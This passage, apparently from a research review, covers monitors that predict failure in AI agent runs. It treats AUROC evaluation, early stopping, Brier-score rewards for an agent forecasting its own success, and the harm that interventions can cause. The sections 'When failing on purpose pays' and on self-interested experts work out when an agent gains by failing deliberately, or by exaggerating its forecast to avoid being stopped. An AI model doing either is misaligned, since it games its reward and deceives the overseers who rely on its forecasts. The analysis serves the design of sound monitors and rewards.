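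PrefixGuard also has information that stated confidence may not reflect, because it reads the agent's actions and the tools' outputs and has learned from thousands of finished runs which patterns come before a failure. A small experiment in *Last Step Matters* supports this explanation. A second model, GLM-5.1, read partial BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and looked for signs such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1 had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence was better, at 0.93 against 0.81. GLM-5.1's halfway score may be too high, because the number of failed searches by that point can reveal the run's final length.

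The mix of runs also helps PrefixGuard. Its TerminalBench data combine 31 models, so it can score well by identifying runs from weak models. *Last Step Matters* calculates AUROC separately for each model and set of questions, which removes that advantage, but a predictor can still score well by identifying hard questions. Neither study compares only runs of the same task by the same agent, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to stop one run and try again.

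Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, made this comparison using repeated attempts. In their pooled data, more than 99.93% of the pairs that AUROC compares came from different combinations of task and model. On one set of coding runs, a score that gave each run the failure rate of the other attempts, ignoring the run itself, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A score that is the same for every attempt at a task can't separate those attempts, and early monitors did little better, with same-task AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. On the same coding runs, same-task AUROC rose to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.65 after twenty. Failures of weaker models were easier to predict. To find how accurate a monitor must be, they replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, stopped some after five turns and used the saved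 tokens for other attempts. Early stopping increased the number of solved tasks only when same-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. On another set of coding runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million. These thresholds apply to stopping runs to save tokens, and a weaker monitor could still be useful to an engineer who only takes a quick look at the runs it flags.

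### Stopping runs with the help of labeled examples

A monitor may be able to tell attempts at the same task apart if it has examples of both successes and failures at that task. Precog-RM, from *Divergent Paths*, uses such examples. A standard text encoder turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers, and a small network condenses the whole run into a single point. The monitor averages the points of known successes at the task and does the same for known failures. Its forecast for a new run depends on which average is closer to that run's point.

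On complete runs, with about 33 labeled attempts per task, the same-task AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.95 across three benchmarks and three models. These tasks were not in the training data, but they included only tasks that the agent solved in some attempts and not in others.

*Divergent Paths* stops a run in progress as soon as the monitor is confident enough of either success or failure. The table shows the results for τ²-bench and BFCL v3, a benchmark of multi-turn function calls.

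| Benchmark | Confidence required | Runs stopped early | Correct predictions among them | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.9 | 45% | 84% | 20% |
| BFCL v3 | 0.9 | 37% | 90% | 16% |
| τ²-bench | 0.8 | 69% | 74% | roughly 40% |
| BFCL v3 | 0.8 | 56% | 77% | roughly 30% |

On AgentClinic, a simulation of medical diagnosis, the predictions were near chance at every confidence level, and the monitor stopped only 25% of runs at the 0.8 level. Agents there can often reach the diagnosis from what they already know, so their questions and test orders are of little use for predicting the outcome.

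If the monitor were well calibrated, at least 90% of its predictions made at a confidence of 0.9 would be correct, and at least 80% of those made at 0.8. In the table, only BFCL v3 at 0.9 meets this standard, so the monitor is somewhat overconfident when it decides to stop. Some of its correct predictions may also come from tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails, where a guess is usually right.

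A user would save fewer steps than the table suggests, because the monitor also stops runs that it predicts will succeed. The user needs the finished work from those runs, so only the predicted failures are worth stopping. In reinforcement learning, the trainer may need only the outcome. *Divergent Paths* tested this with GRPO, which has a model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. The model was Qwen3-8B, and the tasks were customer-service requests from τ²-bench. When the monitor stopped an attempt, its prediction replaced the real outcome as the reward.

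| Early stopping | Training compute saved | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| At 0.8, using labeled runs from the same training, with a quarter of attempts always finished | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| At 0.8, using labeled runs collected beforehand | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| At 0.7, using labeled runs collected beforehand | 63.0% | 28.3% |

Before training, the model's success rate was 20.8%, so the version that saved 47.3% of the compute kept 78% of the improvement from ordinary training. *Divergent Paths* calls this version's performance comparable to ordinary training because the two results are within one standard deviation of each other. With only three training runs per version, the true loss in success rate could be anywhere from zero to about nine percentage points.

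## When the forecast is trained on its score or used to stop runs

A developer can also train an agent to forecast better by adding its forecast score to its reward. But an agent that both acts and forecasts can raise that score either by forecasting more accurately or by making the outcome easier to forecast, for example by failing on purpose. Acting on a forecast creates a related problem, because the action changes the outcome that the evaluator scores the forecast against.

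### A Brier reward at every step

Hathidara used GRPO, the training method from the previous section. Each attempt at a task ends in a success or a failure, and that outcome serves as the label for every forecast made along the way. The reward for the action and forecast at step $t$ is

$$Y + w\left[1-(F_t-Y)^2\right],$$

plus small terms for correct formatting and for spreading the forecasts out. Training then reinforces whatever earned more than the average for that task. In a failed attempt, a forecast of 0.2 earns a Brier reward of 0.96 and a forecast of 0.9 earns 0.19, so training lowers the forecasts in attempts like that one.

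In the offline version, a small agent (Qwen2.5-7B) learned from recordings of its earlier runs. The last two columns show how often the 10% of steps with the highest forecasts belonged to successful runs, relative to all steps.

| Environment | AUROC before | AUROC after | Top 10% before | Top 10% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.55× | 4.33× |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.57× | 4.35× |
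| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 1.11× | 4.35× |

Part of the WebShop gain probably comes from formatting, since the untrained agent rarely gave a readable forecast there.

The choice of score made little difference to AUROC. On WebShop, Hathidara compared six forecast rewards, including the Brier, log and spherical scores, a reward based only on ranking, and one based on the distance $|F-Y|$, which isn't proper. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.88 with overlapping intervals, compared with 0.56 for training without a forecast reward. AUROC doesn't measure the exaggeration that the distance reward encourages, so these results don't show that propriety is unimportant.

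Training also made the agent's token probabilities, previously the better signal, less useful. Their AUROC fell to 0.40 on TextWorld and 0.43 on WebShop because the probabilities had risen overall and were often highest in failed runs. A monitor built on token probabilities therefore needs to be retested after the agent is trained.

### What the agent learned

In the online version, the agent attempted each new ALFWorld task six times during training, and Hathidara tested it on 128 other tasks. Four variants of the reward lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only about 5% of forecasts came from successful runs, and the average forecast fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Over all steps, the trained agents had Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054, and a constant forecast equal to the success rate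 would have scored in the same range. In the first three steps, the agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the roughly 0.15 to 0.16 for a constant forecast.

The spread term may explain some of the remaining error. Two variants added $0.1 \times 4F(1-F)$ to the reward to keep forecasts away from 0 and 1. With an ordinary Brier reward, this moves the best report from $q$ to $(q+0.2)/1.4$, which is 0.18 when $q$ is 0.05. The average forecast in these two variants was 0.16, and their calibration error was about 0.115. The other two variants instead rewarded differences between forecasts for the same task, and their calibration error was about 0.05.

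The agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, training raised AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task over the first three steps, AUROC did not change significantly: it was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both outcomes before and after training, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

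The training method helps explain this result. When all six attempts at a task fail, every forecast is scored against 0, so training lowers the agent's forecasts for that task from the first step onwards. The agent can learn to tell a good attempt from a bad one only from tasks with mixed outcomes. On TextWorld, same-task AUROC did rise, by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three. However, a control agent trained without the Brier reward had about the same AUROC over those three steps, so the reward may not have caused the rise.

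### When failing on purpose pays

Strict propriety assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, but an agent forecasting its own success can. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956.

Suppose the total reward is $Y + k\,[1-(F-Y)^2]$. If the agent has a chance $q$ of success, tries its best and forecasts honestly, it expects

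$$q + k\,[1 - q(1-q)].$$

If it fails on purpose and forecasts 0, it gets no task reward but a perfect forecast score, for a total of $k$. The gain from trying is the difference,

$$q\,[1 - k(1-q)],$$

which is positive only if $q > 1 - 1/k$.

| Forecast weight $k$ | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.3$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 2 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 |
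| 4 | −0.26 | −0.54 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

With $k=2$, the agent does better by deliberately failing any task where its chance of success is below 0.5. When $k$ is 1 or less, trying is always better, although the gain is small on hard tasks.

In the worked example with $k=2$, an agent that fails the interim test has a 0.3 chance of success, so it gets more reward by giving up. If it gives up after every failed test, successes in 100 runs fall from 50 to 35, but its forecast scores improve. It forecasts 0.7 after a pass and 0 after a failure, both correct, so its Brier score at checkpoint 2 improves from 0.21 to 0.105 and its AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.88. Checking the forecasts alone would not reveal the lost successes, so the evaluator also has to compare the agent's success rate with that of an agent trained without the forecast reward.

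The same thing can happen without lying or miscalibration when people forecast their own behavior. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies workers who state how likely they are to take certain actions and receive a payment set by a strictly proper score. A worker's best statement is self-fulfilling, because if she then acts in her own interest, she behaves as she predicted. An agent that can choose its tasks can also improve its average score by choosing ones whose outcomes are nearly certain, because an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$. Sempere and Lawsen make this point about forecasters who choose their questions in human tournaments.

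#### The weights in Hathidara's study

Hathidara's online training used a weight of 1, which is the limit. The only forecast score in each action's reward is the one from that step, so $k$ stays at 1 however long the run is. If a developer instead added up the Brier rewards over a 30-step run, $k$ would be 30. An agent whose forecast stayed at $q$ throughout would then do better by failing any task with less than a 97% chance of success.

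Even at $k=1$, a low forecast weakens the incentive to succeed. Once the agent has stated $F$, a success earns

$$1 + k(2F-1)$$

more than a failure. With $k=1$ this is $2F$, so an agent that has forecast 0.16 gains only 0.32 from succeeding, compared with 1 without the forecast reward. (Two of the four variants gave extra weight to the rarer outcome for each task, which changes these figures.)

Hathidara reports no harm to task success. The trained agents succeeded in 18.9% to 20.3% of ALFWorld runs, compared with 20.1% for the untrained agent. But the control, which received the task reward without the forecast score, didn't improve either, at 18.8%, so the training may have been too weak to change the success rate in either direction. TextWorld is better evidence, because success there rose from 15% to 26% with the Brier reward. The offline version avoids the problem because the outcomes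 in the recordings are fixed.

### Remedies and their limits

Keeping $k$ at 1 or below is meant to give the forecaster a stake in success. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied the same incentive problem in prediction markets, where a company's internal market on a product launch might reward an employee for sabotaging the launch. They identified all the proper scoring rules that never reward such harmful actions, but with $n$ forecasters, a safe mechanism may have to pay roughly $n$ times as much as an unsafe one in the worst case. Training rewards aren't money, so the drawback of a small $k$ is instead that the forecast score becomes a smaller part of what the agent learns from.

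Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that change the outcome they predict in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still correct after it is announced, and they show that the forecast with the best expected score usually isn't one. An agent that reads its own earlier forecasts could change its outcome this way, if a low forecast makes it give up sooner.

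For example, suppose that 0.3 is a fixed point and that lowering the forecast by 10 percentage points lowers the chance of success by 3 points. Under the Brier score, the best report is then 0.15, although the chance of success is 0.255. This report is off by about 10 points, but its expected score is 0.201, compared with 0.210 for the fixed point (lower is better), because the lower forecast makes failure more likely and the outcome easier to predict. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common.

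For a forecast of success or failure, they found scoring rules that make this error as small as the user likes, but these rules penalize the same misreport very unevenly across forecasts. If a change in the forecast can change the true probability by up to half as much, and the user wants errors below one percentage point, their rule penalizes a misreport near 2/3 about 65 times as much as the same misreport near 1/2. A trained model might therefore learn little about forecasts near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, such as success, failure and timeout, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

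Their other remedy changes the training instead of the score. The developer adjusts the forecast while holding the outcome probabilities fixed, then measures the new probabilities and repeats. Training on recorded runs does the first step. In online training, the developer could apply the forecast score only to the forecast's words and the task reward only to the action, whereas Hathidara's method applies their sum to both. Separating the score from the reward removes the direct reward for failing on purpose, but a forecast can still affect later actions if the agent reads it.

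Another possibility is to make forecasters compete. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers advisers whose forecasts determine which action a decision-maker takes. A single adviser gains by steering the decision toward predictable actions. If two advisers compete in a zero-sum game, a more predictable action helps both equally, so neither gains by steering toward it. This may work less well for an agent that takes the actions itself, because if it secretly plans to fail, it knows something its competitor doesn't.

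### Scoring forecasts after someone acts on them

Even an honest forecast is hard to score once it triggers a response. In the worked example, suppose the truthful forecaster raises an alarm whenever the interim test fails. The table shows what an evaluator would record over 100 runs if the engineer ignores the alarms, if she helps and 90% of the flagged runs then succeed, or if each alarm stops the run and the stopped run counts as a failure.

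| | Alarms ignored | Alarms bring help | Alarms stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 50 | 80 | 35 |
| Share of alarms followed by failure | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 56% | 0% |
| Share of failures caught | 70% | 25% | 77% |
| Brier score at checkpoint 2 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The forecasts are identical in all three columns. When the engineer helps, most correct warnings look like false alarms because she prevented the failures. When the alarm stops the run, every warning appears right, including the 15 in runs that would have succeeded.

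Recalibrating the forecasts on these outcomes would make matters worse. If the engineer helps, 90% of runs with a forecast of 0.3 succeed, so recalibration would raise that forecast to 0.9. The alarm then wouldn't go off, she wouldn't help, and only 30% of those runs would succeed. With an alarm threshold of 0.35, no forecast for these runs can match the success rate that results from it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a matching forecast, called a fixed point, always exists if the true probability changes continuously with the forecast, but an alarm threshold makes that probability jump.

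The evaluator should therefore define the forecast as the chance of success *if nobody intervenes* and say so in the question to the forecaster. Scoring it requires outcomes without intervention, which the evaluator can get in several ways:

- **Switch the interventions off.** The monitor records its alarms during a test period, but nobody responds. This provides an unassisted outcome for every run, at the cost of letting avoidable failures happen.
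- **Leave a random share of alarms unanswered.** The evaluator weights the unanswered runs to stand in for the answered ones, as with runs that a monitor stopped. Comparing the two groups also shows how much the help achieves, which here is an increase from 30% to 90%.
- **Continue a copy.** If the evaluator can restore the agent's situation, one copy of the run can get help while another continues alone.

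Estimating the success rate of flagged runs to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 runs whose alarms go unanswered. At the rates above, leaving those alarms unanswered would lose about 48 successes. The engineer also has to choose randomly whether to answer, and make that choice at the first alarm in each run. If she ignores only the alarms that look harmless, the unanswered runs won't be typical of flagged runs.

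An agent whose own forecasts can stop its run has a further reason to distort them. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) criticizes the usual assumption that forecasters don't care how others use their forecasts. Suppose an agent with a 0.3 chance of success will be stopped if its forecast is below 0.35. Reporting 0.35 worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0025, while being stopped would eliminate its 0.3 chance of success. The task reward that discourages deliberate failure therefore also encourages the agent to exaggerate its chances. A separate monitor that gets no reward for the agent's success avoids this conflict.

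### When an accurate monitor lowers success

A monitor can do harm when its interventions are switched on, even if it passed every test without them. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure at each step, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 steps.

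They tried both interventions with and without recalibrated forecasts. The table gives success rates without the monitor and with the best of these four versions.

| Agent | HotpotQA, no monitor | HotpotQA, monitor | ALFWorld, no monitor | ALFWorld, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

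On HotpotQA, the monitor helped none of the agents and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's performance by about 26 points. On ALFWorld, where the agents rarely succeeded anyway, it raised Qwen's success rate by 2.8 points.

The interruptions themselves caused most of the harm. In a test with Qwen on HotpotQA, intervening at random moments reduced success from 57% to 49%. Intervening equally often at moments the monitor chose gave 51%, so using its predictions recovered only about two of the eight points lost. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. After an interruption, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search.

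Vasudev and colleagues describe the trade-off with three rates. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails without the monitor, $r$ the share of those failures that become successes with it, and $d$ the share of successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

so the monitor helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. They recommend measuring these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a monitor. In their 50-task pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld, $p$ was 0.89, $r$ was 0.12 and $d$ was 0.56. The threshold was therefore 0.82, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points.

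The condition holds exactly when the monitor rescues more runs than it spoils, so the pilot only needs to measure the success rates with and without the monitor. The values of $r$ and $d$ can also mislead, because an agent's results vary between attempts even without a monitor. If every task had a 0.5 chance of success, a monitor that did nothing would appear to rescue half of the failures and spoil half of the successes. Running the agent twice without the monitor would show how much of $r$ and $d$ is due to chance.

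A pilot of 50 tasks is also small. If 20 of them have different outcomes with and without the monitor, the difference in success rates has a standard error of 9 points, so the pilot would probably detect a collapse like MiniMax's but not a gain of 3 points.

Better predictions alone wouldn't have helped much on HotpotQA. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points, but that requires twice as many runs and a perfect judge of finished work. These limits apply to two deliberately simple interventions. The engineer's ten-minute check from the first section is less risky because she can inspect the work without changing it and intervene only if she finds a fault.
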